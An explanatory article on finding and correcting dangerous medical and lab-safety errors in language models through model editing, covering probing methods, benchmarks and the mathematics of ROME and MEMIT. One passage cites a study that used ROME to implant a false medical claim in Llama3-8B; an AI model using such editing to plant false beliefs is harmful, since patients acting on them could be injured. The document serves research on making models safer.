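# Correcting dangerous medical and other safety-critical errors in language models by editing

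## What it means to edit a medical belief in a language model

Model editing means changing a trained language model's answer about a chosen fact without retraining the whole model or changing its other answers. Researchers first developed it for encyclopedia facts such as birthplaces. In medicine, the facts are doses, side effects, contraindications (reasons to withhold a treatment from a particular patient) and comparisons between treatments, and an error can injure someone who acts on it.

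Suppose someone asks a language model for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol (called acetaminophen in the US) for an adult, and it answers 6,000 mg. The NHS's *Paracetamol for adults* sets the limit at eight 500 mg tablets, or 4,000 mg, in 24 hours. The FDA's *Don't Overuse Acetaminophen* gives the same daily maximum and applies it to the total from all the medicines a person takes. An overdose can cause severe liver damage, and according to Harvard Health's *Acetaminophen safety*, even doses close to 4,000 mg could be toxic to the liver in some people.

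### How a wrong fact gets into a model and stays there

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, adds one of those tokens to the answer, and repeats the computation with the longer text. The numbers that govern this computation are called parameters, or weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each next token in a very large body of text. The finished model uses these weights to produce a figure such as 4,000 mg for paracetamol when a question calls for it; the figure isn't stored as a line of text.

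Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this process produces false statements even when the training text contains none. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their analysis predicts that the model will invent an answer for at least 20% of birthdays. Later training often fails to correct this, because most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing scores better. The maximum dose of a rarely prescribed drug is probably much like a birthday, since little about the dose can be inferred from the drug's name. Paracetamol is mentioned widely online, so an error about it would more likely come from conflicting or outdated text.

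One wrong figure can lead to more errors later in an answer, because each token depends on the ones before it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes this as a snowball effect. A model can also use a stored fact in an answer that never mentions it. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked inside its model Claude while it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an intermediate step that represented Texas, and when they swapped it for California, the output changed from Austin to Sacramento. A model might use a stored maximum dose in the same way when it works out how many tablets a patient can take.

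A model's weights stop changing once training ends. A user's correction only adds text to that conversation's input, so the next user gets 6,000 mg again. Newer medical evidence does not reach the weights either. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5, and the NHS last reviewed its paracetamol page on 24 March 2026, so any change it made then would be missing from that model's training data.

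### What "belief" means

In the behavioural sense needed for model editing, a belief is a stable tendency to answer a question the same way however it is worded. This definition makes no claim about inner states. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a similar definition from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes a statement if its answers to direct questions consistently agree with it. The paper cautions that question-answering covers only a narrow range of behaviour, so consistency there may not carry over to other settings.

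Belief in this sense comes in degrees, and small models have less of it. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) tested models of about 100 million parameters on pairs of paraphrased questions. The two answers matched for 69.5% of the pairs in one dataset and 25.8% in another. Much more capable models do better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested each model in three domains, one of which was deciding whether a patient needs a test for chronic kidney disease. Each domain had 500 cases, and the model answered 16 different prompts about every case. They inferred a single number for each case from some of the responses, treated it as a degree of belief, and used it to predict the other responses. The predictions ranked those responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models and were much less accurate for weaker ones. Most editing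 experiments have used open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the beliefs researchers tried to correct may be less settled than those of the largest models.

One right answer after an edit is weak evidence that the model's belief has changed. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, edited an 8-billion-parameter model and found that it often gave the new answer to an open question but failed to pick it from a list that also included the old one. They call this surface compliance. A paracetamol edit with the same defect would yield 4,000 mg in free text and 6,000 mg in a multiple-choice question. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), who studied a 70-billion-parameter model in *Believe It or Not*, count a belief as deep if the model uses it in related tasks, keeps it when challenged and represents it internally as it does facts from ordinary training.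 Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use before they call an internal representation belief-like. An edit can pass every behavioural test without meeting these stricter standards. For a patient who reads the answer, the model's behaviour is what matters, so behavioural tests can be enough if they cover a wide enough range of questions.

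### Four ways to correct a fact

Many editing methods start from a triple of subject, relation and object. In *Editing Factual Knowledge and Explanatory Ability of Medical Large Language Models*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) give the example (primaquine, side effect, nausea) for the antimalarial drug primaquine. The subject and relation become a question, "What side effect is caused by Primaquine?", and the object becomes the answer. To test an editing method, they replace "nausea" with a false target, "stinging". Using a false target rules out the possibility that the model would have given the same answer without the edit. Correcting the paracetamol error requires the triple (paracetamol, maximum daily adult dose, 4,000 mg).

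A weight edit puts this triple into the model's weights. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. Locate-then-edit methods find the weights most closely tied to the fact and change them. If W is the table of weights in one layer, the method computes a small change ΔW and replaces W with W + ΔW. Meta-learning methods train a second network to compute the change. Other methods leave the original weights in place and train a few additional ones alongside them. Changing existing weights doesn't make the model slower to answer, but the model also uses those weights to answer questions about other drugs.

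An external-memory edit leaves the original weights alone and stores the correction separately. In SERAC, a method from 2022, a classifier checks whether each incoming question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If so, a separate model answers; otherwise, the original model does. Other systems store the correction as text or as lists of numbers taken from inside the model. The original weights still encode the 6,000 mg figure, so the model gives it again whenever the classifier fails to recognise a question about paracetamol.

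Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a set of examples, such as several hundred questions and answers about safe dosing. Because adjusting every weight takes substantial computing resources, developers often use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weights and train two thin matrices alongside them. With input x, the layer's output changes from Wx to Wx + (α/r)BAx, where A and B are the new matrices, r is their narrow dimension and α scales their effect. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and r = 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Weight edits can also use adapters, but they target one fact, while fine-tuning targets a whole set of examples. The distinction is not sharp, since Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned on 40,000 synthetic documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web texts, to implant a single claim and its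 supporting details.

When a user asks a question, retrieval finds relevant documents and adds their text to the model's input. For a question about paracetamol, the system would fetch the NHS page, so the model's input would include "do not take more than 8 tablets". When the NHS revises the page, the system needs only the new copy. Retrieval also leaves the old figure in the weights, so the answer depends on whether the search finds the right page and whether the model follows it.

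### Four measures of success

Researchers judge a correction by comparing the model before and after it. Efficacy is the share of edited questions on which the model gives the intended answer. Generality is the share of reworded versions of those questions on which it gives that answer. Locality is the share of answers to unrelated questions that the edit leaves unchanged. Transfer is whether the model uses the corrected fact in tasks that do not ask for it directly, such as explaining, reasoning or recommending treatment. Papers use different names for these measures. Ren and colleagues call efficacy "reliability" and transfer "portability", while what Slocum and colleagues call "generality" is closer to transfer.

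| Measure | Test for the paracetamol edit | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult?" | 4,000 mg | 6,000 mg |
| Generality | "Over 24 hours, how much paracetamol can a grown-up take at most?" | 4,000 mg | 6,000 mg |
| Locality | "What is the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen for an adult?" | The same answer as before the edit | A new answer, such as 4,000 mg |
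| Transfer | "I take 1,000 mg of paracetamol four times a day. Can I add a cold remedy with 500 mg of it, twice a day?" | No: the total would be 5,000 mg | Yes: the total is below 6,000 mg |

For this edit, a generality of 70% would mean that three wordings in ten still fail to produce the safe limit. Locality measures whether an answer stays the same, regardless of whether it is correct, so a model that gave the wrong ibuprofen dose before the edit passes if it gives the same wrong dose afterwards. A model can also score well on some measures while failing another. If it replied "4,000 mg" to every question, it would have perfect efficacy and generality but almost no locality, which is why Xu and colleagues report an average that accounts for both successful editing and damage elsewhere.

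Someone also has to decide which questions count as unrelated to the edit. An edit about paracetamol should leave the ibuprofen limit unchanged, but it may have to change the advice on a painkiller that combines codeine with paracetamol. Ren and colleagues place other names for the same subject under portability, so in their scheme a question about Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, tests whether the edit transfers.

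### Why medicine is harder than encyclopedia facts

Drug names make editing harder. According to the FDA, more than 600 medicines contain acetaminophen, and a prescription label may shorten the name to "APAP" or "Acetam". A correction about acetaminophen has to apply to all of these names. A correction also shouldn't change what the model says about other drugs with similar names. Primaquine and chloroquine, for example, share an ending and are both used against malaria, but they are different drugs with different doses.

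Unlike a birthplace, a medical recommendation also depends on who is asking, and a triple has no place for such conditions. The NHS notes that people who weigh less than 50 kg may need a lower dose of paracetamol, and that the drug may not suit those with liver or kidney conditions or those dependent on alcohol. A Government of Canada (2016) leaflet on acetaminophen cautions that the safe maximum may be below the one on the label for people who have liver disease or take three or more alcoholic drinks every day. An edit that makes the model answer "4,000 mg" to everyone would score perfectly on efficacy and could still harm such a patient.

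Finally, a doctor or patient needs to know why the corrected fact is true. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, argue that a medical model must apply an updated fact to clinical situations it has not seen and explain its reasoning. An edit that supplies only a number gives the model little basis for doing either. Its advice is not safe if it states the right dose limit but justifies it with an invented mechanism or recommends a regimen that exceeds it.

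### From general editing to medical editing

Methods for updating single facts existed by 2021, but several of the techniques that later work builds on date from 2022. These include ROME, which locates and rewrites a fact in one layer; MEND, which trains a network to compute the weight change; and SERAC. MEMIT then extended ROME to many facts at once. Xu and colleagues describe their 2024 paper, which introduced the MedLaSA method, as the first to propose editing the facts and explanations in medical language models. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced MedEditBench, a benchmark drawn from medical examination questions, and *MedMKEB* introduced one for models that read medical images. In *MedKIT* (2026), Thede, Atri and colleagues added a test built on successive results from cancer trials.

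## Finding the wrong beliefs that could hurt someone

A single wrong answer doesn't show what a model believes. If it gives 6,000 mg as the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, that figure may be a settled belief, a limit from old guidance, a guess, or an error that appears only when the question is worded a certain way. Each needs a different repair. Some editing experiments keep only the questions a model gets wrong, which confirms that there is an error but doesn't show what kind it is.

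### Four kinds of error

A model with a stable false belief gives the same wrong answer however the question is worded. Editing suits this case best because there is one definite answer to replace.

An outdated belief, which used to be right, can be just as stable. An edit can replace it too, but the new answer may also go out of date, so retrieval may be better for guidance that changes often. A doctor reading a ten-year-old record may also still need the old rule.

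Sometimes the model hasn't learned the fact, so it gives a different figure each time or answers "I don't know." The repair then has to add the fact through an edit, fine-tuning or retrieval, because there is no wrong belief to replace.

Finally, a model may have the right answer but fail to give it when the question is worded in certain ways. It might answer 4,000 mg for "paracetamol" and 6,000 mg for "APAP". Editing the answer for "paracetamol" would achieve little. The repair should target the wordings that fail, for example by using software to replace brand names and abbreviations with the standard drug name before the question reaches the model.

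Some errors don't come from stored facts, so editing a single fact wouldn't fix them. *Expert-Guided Prompting and Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Medical Service Question Answering* (2025) examined 50 wrong answers from a 4-billion-parameter model that used retrieval. It attributed 42.4% of the errors to faulty reasoning from relevant documents and 15.3% to misread questions.

### Probing the paracetamol belief

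The following steps help to tell the four cases apart.

1. Write down the right answer and its source before asking anything. Here it is the NHS limit of 4,000 mg, along with the date when the NHS last reviewed the page. Note the exceptions too, so that a cautious answer about a light patient doesn't count as an error. Keep earlier versions of the guidance, to check whether a wrong answer was once right.
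2. Ask open questions that don't suggest a figure. Yes-or-no questions can mislead badly. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, found that MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, agreed with both the current and the outdated recommendation, whatever the year in the question, in 52.73% of cases.
3. Use about ten wordings. Vary the drug's name, the unit (milligrams, grams, tablets) and the language. In *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, 13.8% of the Arabic answers were harmful or contradicted guidelines, against 8.0% of the English ones, although the difference in safety scores was not statistically significant.
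4. Repeat each wording many times, in a new conversation each time. If the model gives a dangerous answer with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error that occurs 5% of the time, 20 tries give a 64% chance of catching it, and it takes 59 to reach 95%.
5. Ask again with the NHS text in the input. If the model still answers 6,000 mg, it has more wrong with it than a missing fact.

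Repeating each test matters even for strong models. In *HealthCraft* (2026), a test environment for emergency medicine, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 37.9% of tasks at least once in three tries but only 13.8% all three times, so its result varied between tries on about a quarter of the tasks.

| Pattern of answers | Likely error | Repair to consider |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 mg almost every time, and no earlier guidance gave that limit | Stable false belief | An edit |
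| The same wrong figure almost every time, and earlier guidance did give it | Outdated belief | An edit, or retrieval if the guidance changes often |
| Scattered figures, or "I don't know" | No knowledge | Retrieval, fine-tuning or an edit that adds the fact |
| 4,000 mg under most wordings, but reliably wrong under a few | Knowledge that fails under some wordings | A repair aimed at those wordings |

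Real results will often be less clear-cut, and what counts as "almost every time" is a matter of judgement. Wrong answers also differ in how much harm they could do. *HandsOnAid* (Salvi, Muna and Mushfique, 2026) lists twelve dangerous first-aid instructions, such as removing an object embedded in a wound, and gives any answer containing one of them at most 1 out of 5, however good the rest is. A similar rule for paracetamol would treat 6,000 mg as a much worse answer than 3,000 mg, because 3,000 mg might leave someone in pain but is far less likely to injure them.

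### Which medical facts to check first

Asking about one fact 59 times in each of ten wordings produces 590 answers, so it helps to know where dangerous errors are likely to be.

Contraindications are a good place to start. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) sampled three indications (conditions the drug treats) and three contraindications for each of 574 drugs in PrimeKG, a database that links drugs to diseases. They then looked for these facts in Wikipedia articles and in abstracts from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. They found 20.33% of the indications but only 9.81% of the contraindications in Wikipedia. In the PubMed abstracts they found 26.31% and 11.44%, even though half of the abstracts came from searches for adverse effects and contraindications.

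Well-known drugs have longer articles about everything, so the study compared each drug with itself. For one drug, let I⁺ and I⁻ be the numbers of indications that the text names and omits, C⁺ and C⁻ the same for contraindications, and N the total number of facts. The pooled odds ratio is

OR = Σ(I⁺C⁻/N) ÷ Σ(I⁻C⁺/N),

where each sum runs over all the drugs. A drug with two of its three indications named, and one of its three contraindications, would have a ratio of (2 × 2) ÷ (1 × 1) = 4 on its own. For Wikipedia and PubMed combined, the pooled ratio was 2.19, so the odds of finding a benefit were about twice the odds of finding a safety limit for the same drug.

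The official FDA labels, which the study found for 472 of the drugs, included indications and contraindications at similar rates, 23.73% and 22.88%. Both figures are low partly because PrimeKG often records a narrow disease subtype where a label gives only the broader name. The "Contraindications" section of the labels included only 2.61% of contraindications, because most of the warnings were elsewhere in the label. Anyone who uses a label as the reference for a probe should therefore search all of it.

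Language models had the same weakness. Rayeed and colleagues tested five sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 on questions with five options, where guessing would score 20%. Accuracy on indications rose from 31.50% at 0.5 billion parameters to 49.83% at 14 billion, while accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22.17% and 27.17% at every size. The models may have learned fewer contraindications because their training text contained fewer, but the study shows only a correlation. It also tested no large commercial models, which might do better.

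Models with poor scores failed in different ways. In a harder version of the test, with a "Not enough information" option, OLMo-2-7B chose a wrong disease on 64.0% of contraindication questions, while Granite-3.1-8B declined to answer 67.5% of them. Granite answered fewer questions correctly (12.8% against 33.0%) but was arguably safer. OLMo's wrong choices could be guesses or false beliefs, and finding out which would require repeating and rewording the questions.

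For 135 contraindications named on the FDA label, replacing a passage from Wikipedia and PubMed with one from the label raised the accuracy of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from 40.0% to 55.8%. Rayeed and colleagues conclude that such errors come from missing text and not from an inability to reason about risk. But the models still missed more than four in ten questions when given the label passage, so missing text is probably not the whole problem.

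#### Guidance that has changed

Recently revised recommendations are another likely source of harm. Guan and colleagues built the benchmark TempoMed-Bench from 721 differences between clinical guidelines and earlier versions from the same organisations. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two answers that match neither, and "I don't know", so the option a model chooses gives a first indication of what kind of error it has made.

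| Model | Current | Outdated | Matches neither | "I don't know" | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.69% | 15.05% | 2.87% | 2.50% | 8.89% |
| GPT-4o | 44.95% | 7.59% | 1.67% | 36.67% | 9.12% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.92% | 25.29% | 14.01% | 5.59% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.64% | 23.81% | 16.09% | 0.46% | 0.00% |

GPT-5 chose the outdated recommendation five times as often as the two wrong recommendations that match neither guideline put together. A model picking at random among the three would choose those two twice as often as the outdated one. Many of these errors therefore look like outdated beliefs, although an outdated recommendation may just be a more plausible guess.

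Accuracy fell steadily for more recent guidelines, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff, plausibly because newer recommendations appear in fewer documents. A model may therefore not have learned a guideline even if it was published before the cutoff.

The models were also poor at matching a recommendation to its year. Their accuracy on questions about the earlier guideline was 25.37% to 53.89% of their accuracy on the current one. Another test varied the year in the question from 2000 to 2026 and asked whether the model agreed with the old and the new recommendation. A model with the correct history would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year of the update. GPT-5 did so in 3.64% of cases, which appears to be two out of 55, and its answers followed no coherent pattern in 78.18%. The three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters never switched at the right point.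 A model's answer about when a rule changed therefore can't reliably replace a dated document.

Guan and colleagues then gave two models access to agentic search, in which the model decides what to look up and which tools to use. The results depended on the combination of model and search system:

| Model | Search system | Current guideline | Earlier guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.35% |
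| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.93% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.20% | 29.56% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.73% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.87% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.55% | 43.62% |

GPT-5's starting score here is higher than the 70.69% in the main test, probably because this comparison leaves out invalid and "I don't know" answers. Changes ranged from a loss of 3.15 points to a gain of 14.14, the latter on historical questions. On questions about current advice, which is what a patient needs, the largest gain was 5.6 points. In one reported failure, the system found the right guideline, but a web search added documents that may have conflicted with it, and the model answered wrongly.

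#### Rare facts

Rare diseases and rarely used treatments are a third concern, and there is evidence about editing facts of this kind. In *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) took facts from SNOMED CT, a large database of clinical terms, and counted the PubMed documents that mention both the subject and the object of each fact. They called a fact rare if it had fewer than 10 such documents, which made 22,952 of their 28,375 test facts rare. Before editing, the 2.7-billion-parameter medical model BioMedLM was 22.86% less accurate, in relative terms, on rare facts than on common ones with at least 1,000 documents.

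They then compared five editing methods: ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which edit the model's weights; IKE, which puts the new fact and some worked examples in the model's input; and fine-tuning a single layer.

| Method | Efficacy, rare facts | Generality, rare facts | Generality, common facts | Locality, rare facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.02% | 68.42% | 72.54% | 83.70% |
| MEMIT | 86.21% | 47.36% | 50.00% | 98.10% |
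| MEND | 91.32% | 46.75% | 49.86% | 89.60% |
| IKE | 83.87% | 43.70% | 48.76% | 97.81% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 32.52% | 40.36% | 44.62% | 96.80% |

Edits to rare facts carried over to reworded questions less often than edits to common facts, by about three to five points. The gap between ROME and the other editing methods was much larger. ROME's edits carried over best but also changed about 16% of unrelated answers. With every other method, the model still failed more than half of the reworded questions about rare facts. After such an edit, a model that lacked a fact may give it only when the question is worded in certain ways.

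Yi and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to facts with several right answers, which made up 90.4% of the rare facts. Their test checks for one particular answer, so a model that gives a different correct one can count as wrong. Contraindications often have this form, since many drugs are unsafe for several groups of people. It's worth checking the model's answer against the complete list before editing a contraindication, because the edit could otherwise replace one true warning with another.

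### Hazards outside medicine

Researchers have measured many errors that language models make about laboratory and chemical hazards, but they have hardly begun to correct them by editing the models. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. GPT-4o answered up to 86.55% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. When models had to list the hazards in a scenario themselves, the highest score was GPT-4o-mini's 67.85%. It scored highest partly because it wrote longer lists, and it fell behind GPT-4o when every model had to list the same number of hazards.

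One of GPT-4o's errors looks like a candidate for editing. When asked which pair of chemicals is more toxic together than their separate effects would suggest, it chose benzene and carbon tetrachloride instead of alcohol and chlorinated solvents. The benchmark's published results don't include repeated, reworded questions that would show whether this was a stable belief. The most common failure was misjudging which hazards matter most, which no single fact would correct. Fine-tuning improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by roughly 5 to 10%, while basic retrieval made GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 less accurate.

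Newer models have similar trouble when they can't choose from a list. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested models as planners for laboratory robots. GPT-5.2 scored 76.4% on multiple-choice questions but 53.7% when it had to identify the hazards and plan a safe response. People scored 92.0% and 87.3%. In *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.8% on 756 questions about what to conclude or do during an experiment. That benchmark covers laboratory judgement in general, and none of its five main categories is safety. A wrong answer on either test could come from misreading an image as easily as from a false belief about a chemical.

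*MolEdit* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to editing chemical knowledge. It edits molecule language models, which translate between a molecule's structure and a written description of it. The paper points out that Tox21, a toxicity dataset, at first labelled several toxic molecules as non-toxic, and that a model could learn and repeat such mistakes. The method adds small trained modules to the model and stores a record of each edited molecule. The modules switch on only if every part of a new input resembles something in that record. This is meant to stop an edit about the anti-inflammatory celecoxib from changing answers about the antibiotic sulfamethoxazole, which shares a chemical group with it.

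The method worked well on the paper's own benchmark. For descriptions generated by one of the two models tested, edited outputs scored 0.978 out of 1 for overlap with the reference text, compared with 0.928 for the best alternative. But the benchmark scores whole descriptions by their similarity to a reference, so it doesn't test beliefs about hazards. A long description could score almost perfectly with "toxic" in place of "non-toxic". Testing those beliefs would require asking the model about toxicity directly.

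Evidence on household dangers is thinner. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) describes a model that planned to clean a sink with both bleach and ammonia, a dangerous mixture, because it was told to use the available cleaners. The paper attributes this to a lack of chemical knowledge, but one bad plan can't establish that, since the model may have had the fact and failed to use it. A separate program checked the plan against safety rules and rejected it, but this didn't change the model's beliefs.

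Salvi and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on 4,441 first-aid questions and answers. Its average score on 41 new emergency questions rose from 1.26 to 2.34 out of 5, and to 2.51 with retrieval. The number of answers that at least one of four AI judges flagged as dangerous fell from 16 to 9. Some errors probably reflected missing knowledge, since only three of the training answers contained the standard ratio of 30 chest compressions to 2 breaths.

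A search found no studies that use editing to correct beliefs about first aid, poisoning or household safety. The nearest example, *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024), used editing to add a false medical belief instead. When asked what breast milk cures, Llama3-8B answered "Nothing" before it was edited with ROME and "pink eye" afterward.

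## Writing a correction into the model's weights

When probing shows that a model reliably gives the same wrong answer, a developer can try to overwrite the error in the weights. The best-known methods, called locate-then-edit, first find the layers to change and then use a formula to calculate the change.

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to this state through an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the three general methods described below, change the feed-forward blocks.

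### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find which hidden states matter when a model recalls a fact. The method runs the same question through the model in three ways. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with "What diseases can amoxicillin treat?", whose expected answer is tonsillitis.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the question normally. The researcher records the probability of "tonsillitis" and every hidden state along the way.
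2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the numbers that represent "amoxicillin" before they reach the first layer. This removes much of the information about which drug the question names, so the probability of "tonsillitis" falls.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one hidden state from the clean run, for one token at one layer. If the probability recovers, that state carries information that the answer depends on. The researcher repeats this run for every combination of token and layer.

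The total effect of the noise is the clean probability minus the corrupted one. The indirect effect of a hidden state is the restored probability minus the corrupted one. If the clean, corrupted and restored probabilities were 60%, 10% and 35%, the total effect would be 50 percentage points and the indirect effect would be 25.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single internal state to its noise-free value, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring only a feed-forward block's output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention block. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the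 model reaches the end of the subject's name. Their editing experiments supported this, since edits worked best at that token and in the middle layers.

Those results are averages, and tracing may be a poorer guide to any single fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports differences between where causal tracing locates facts and where editing succeeds. ROME uses averaged tracing results to preset one layer per model, such as layer 6 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, rather than tracing each fact before editing it.

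### ROME: one fact in one layer

Each feed-forward block contains two tables of weights. ROME treats the second one as a map W from keys to values. The key k is the list of numbers the table receives at the last token of a drug's name. The value v = Wk is what the table adds to the hidden state, and later layers use it to produce an answer. To correct a fact, ROME computes a new table that maps the drug's key to a different value.

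It first computes the key, k\*, by placing about 50 short random texts in front of the name and averaging the results, so that the key doesn't depend on one particular sentence. It then searches for the new value, v\*. The weights stay fixed during this search while an algorithm adjusts v\* until the model gives the intended answer. A penalty discourages changes to the way the model completes "[subject] is a", so that primaquine, for instance, remains a drug. Finally, ROME writes the pair into the table:

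Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the new value and the current one. C summarises the directions in which the keys of other facts tend to lie, and multiplying by its inverse turns the update away from the most crowded directions. The division ensures that k\* produces exactly v\*. The change is rank-one, meaning that it is the product of a single column and a single row of numbers. It shifts every value along the same line, by an amount that depends on how closely its key resembles k\*.

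On CounterFact, a set of counterfactual edits to general facts, ROME reached 99.9% efficacy and 99.1% generality in GPT-J. For related subjects that should have kept their old answer, the score fell from 83.0% to 78.9%. These scores only require the desired answer to be more probable than the alternative, so the model can score well without producing it.

Two of the paper's stated limitations matter for medicine. ROME edits work in one direction, so a fact and its reverse need separate edits. An edit that teaches a model that a drug should be avoided in pregnancy might not change its answer to "Which drugs should I avoid in pregnancy?" The paper also didn't investigate numerical knowledge, such as a drug's maximum dose.

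### Two drugs with similar keys

A two-by-two table, W, shows how an edit to one drug can change another. W starts as the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The drug to correct has the key (1, 0), so its current value is also (1, 0), but its value should be (0, 1). A similar drug has the key (0.8, 0.6) and the value (0.8, 0.6), which is already right. Both keys have length 1, and the overlap between them is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8.

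With no protection for other drugs, C drops out of ROME's formula and the update is the gap multiplied by the edited key. The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Writing each matrix row by row, with a semicolon between the rows:

ΔW = [−1, 0; 1, 0], so the new table is [0, 0; 1, 1].

The edited drug now gives (0, 1), as intended. But the similar drug's output also shifts, by 0.8 times as much, from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4).

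To protect the similar drug exactly, the update must have no effect on its key. In two dimensions, this leaves only the direction at right angles to that key, which is (0.6, −0.8). The edited drug's key has an overlap of just 0.6 with this direction, so the update has to be 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 times as large to close the same gap:

ΔW = [−1, 1.33; 1, −1.33], so the new table is [0, 1.33; 1, −0.33].

The larger update can do damage elsewhere, as a third drug with the key (0, 1) shows:

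| Drug | Value before | After the unprotected edit | After protecting the similar drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, key (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Similar, key (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Third, key (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.33, −0.33) |

The protected edit changes the third drug, which the unprotected edit leaves alone. No edit could protect both the third drug and the one already protected, because their keys together fill the two available dimensions. Real tables have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room, but they also hold far more facts.

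The update needed to correct the output for one drug while protecting the output for another grows steeply as their keys become more alike. For two keys of length 1 with overlap c, it must be 1/√(1 − c²) times as large as it would be without the protection, which is 3.2 times for an overlap of 0.95 and 7.1 times for 0.99. If the keys are identical, no change to this table can correct one output without changing the other.

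Keys this similar do occur. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the general form of the 0.8 in the example. A fact with key k receives a share p of the edit's change, where

p = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk ÷ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*.

In models of up to 13 billion parameters, the overlap p was close to 0 for most pairs of subjects, and it was generally lower in larger models of the same family. But in GPT-J's first layer, p was 1.00 for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", and also for Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. An edit to that layer that changed either man's native language to French would also change the other's.

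The names in each pair end alike, which may partly explain the result, since the key comes from the last token of the name. Primaquine and chloroquine also end alike. Hu and colleagues studied general subjects, so their results don't show that drug names collide, and editing methods usually change layers after the first. Still, anyone editing a fact about one drug should measure how much that drug's key overlaps with the keys of drugs that have similar names or belong to the same class, protect the closest ones, and retest the model on all of them afterwards.

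### MEMIT: many facts across several layers

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to batch edits. MEMIT places the keys of all the new facts side by side in a matrix K₁ and the gaps between their new and current values in a matrix R. The update to one layer is

ΔW = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

C₀ represents the facts already in the layer. Nobody has a list of everything a model has learned, so MEMIT estimates C₀ from a sample of text. It then multiplies the estimate by a weight λ, typically 15,000. A higher λ protects old facts better but makes new ones harder to write. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between ROME and MEMIT is that ROME requires the layer to output the new value exactly, while MEMIT minimises the combined error on new and old facts, so a new value can end up slightly off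 target.

MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first calculates the total change required in the hidden state at layer 8. The update to layer 3 produces a sixth of that change, the update to layer 4 produces a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 produces the rest. The algorithm recalculates the hidden states after each update because changing one layer alters the next layer's input.

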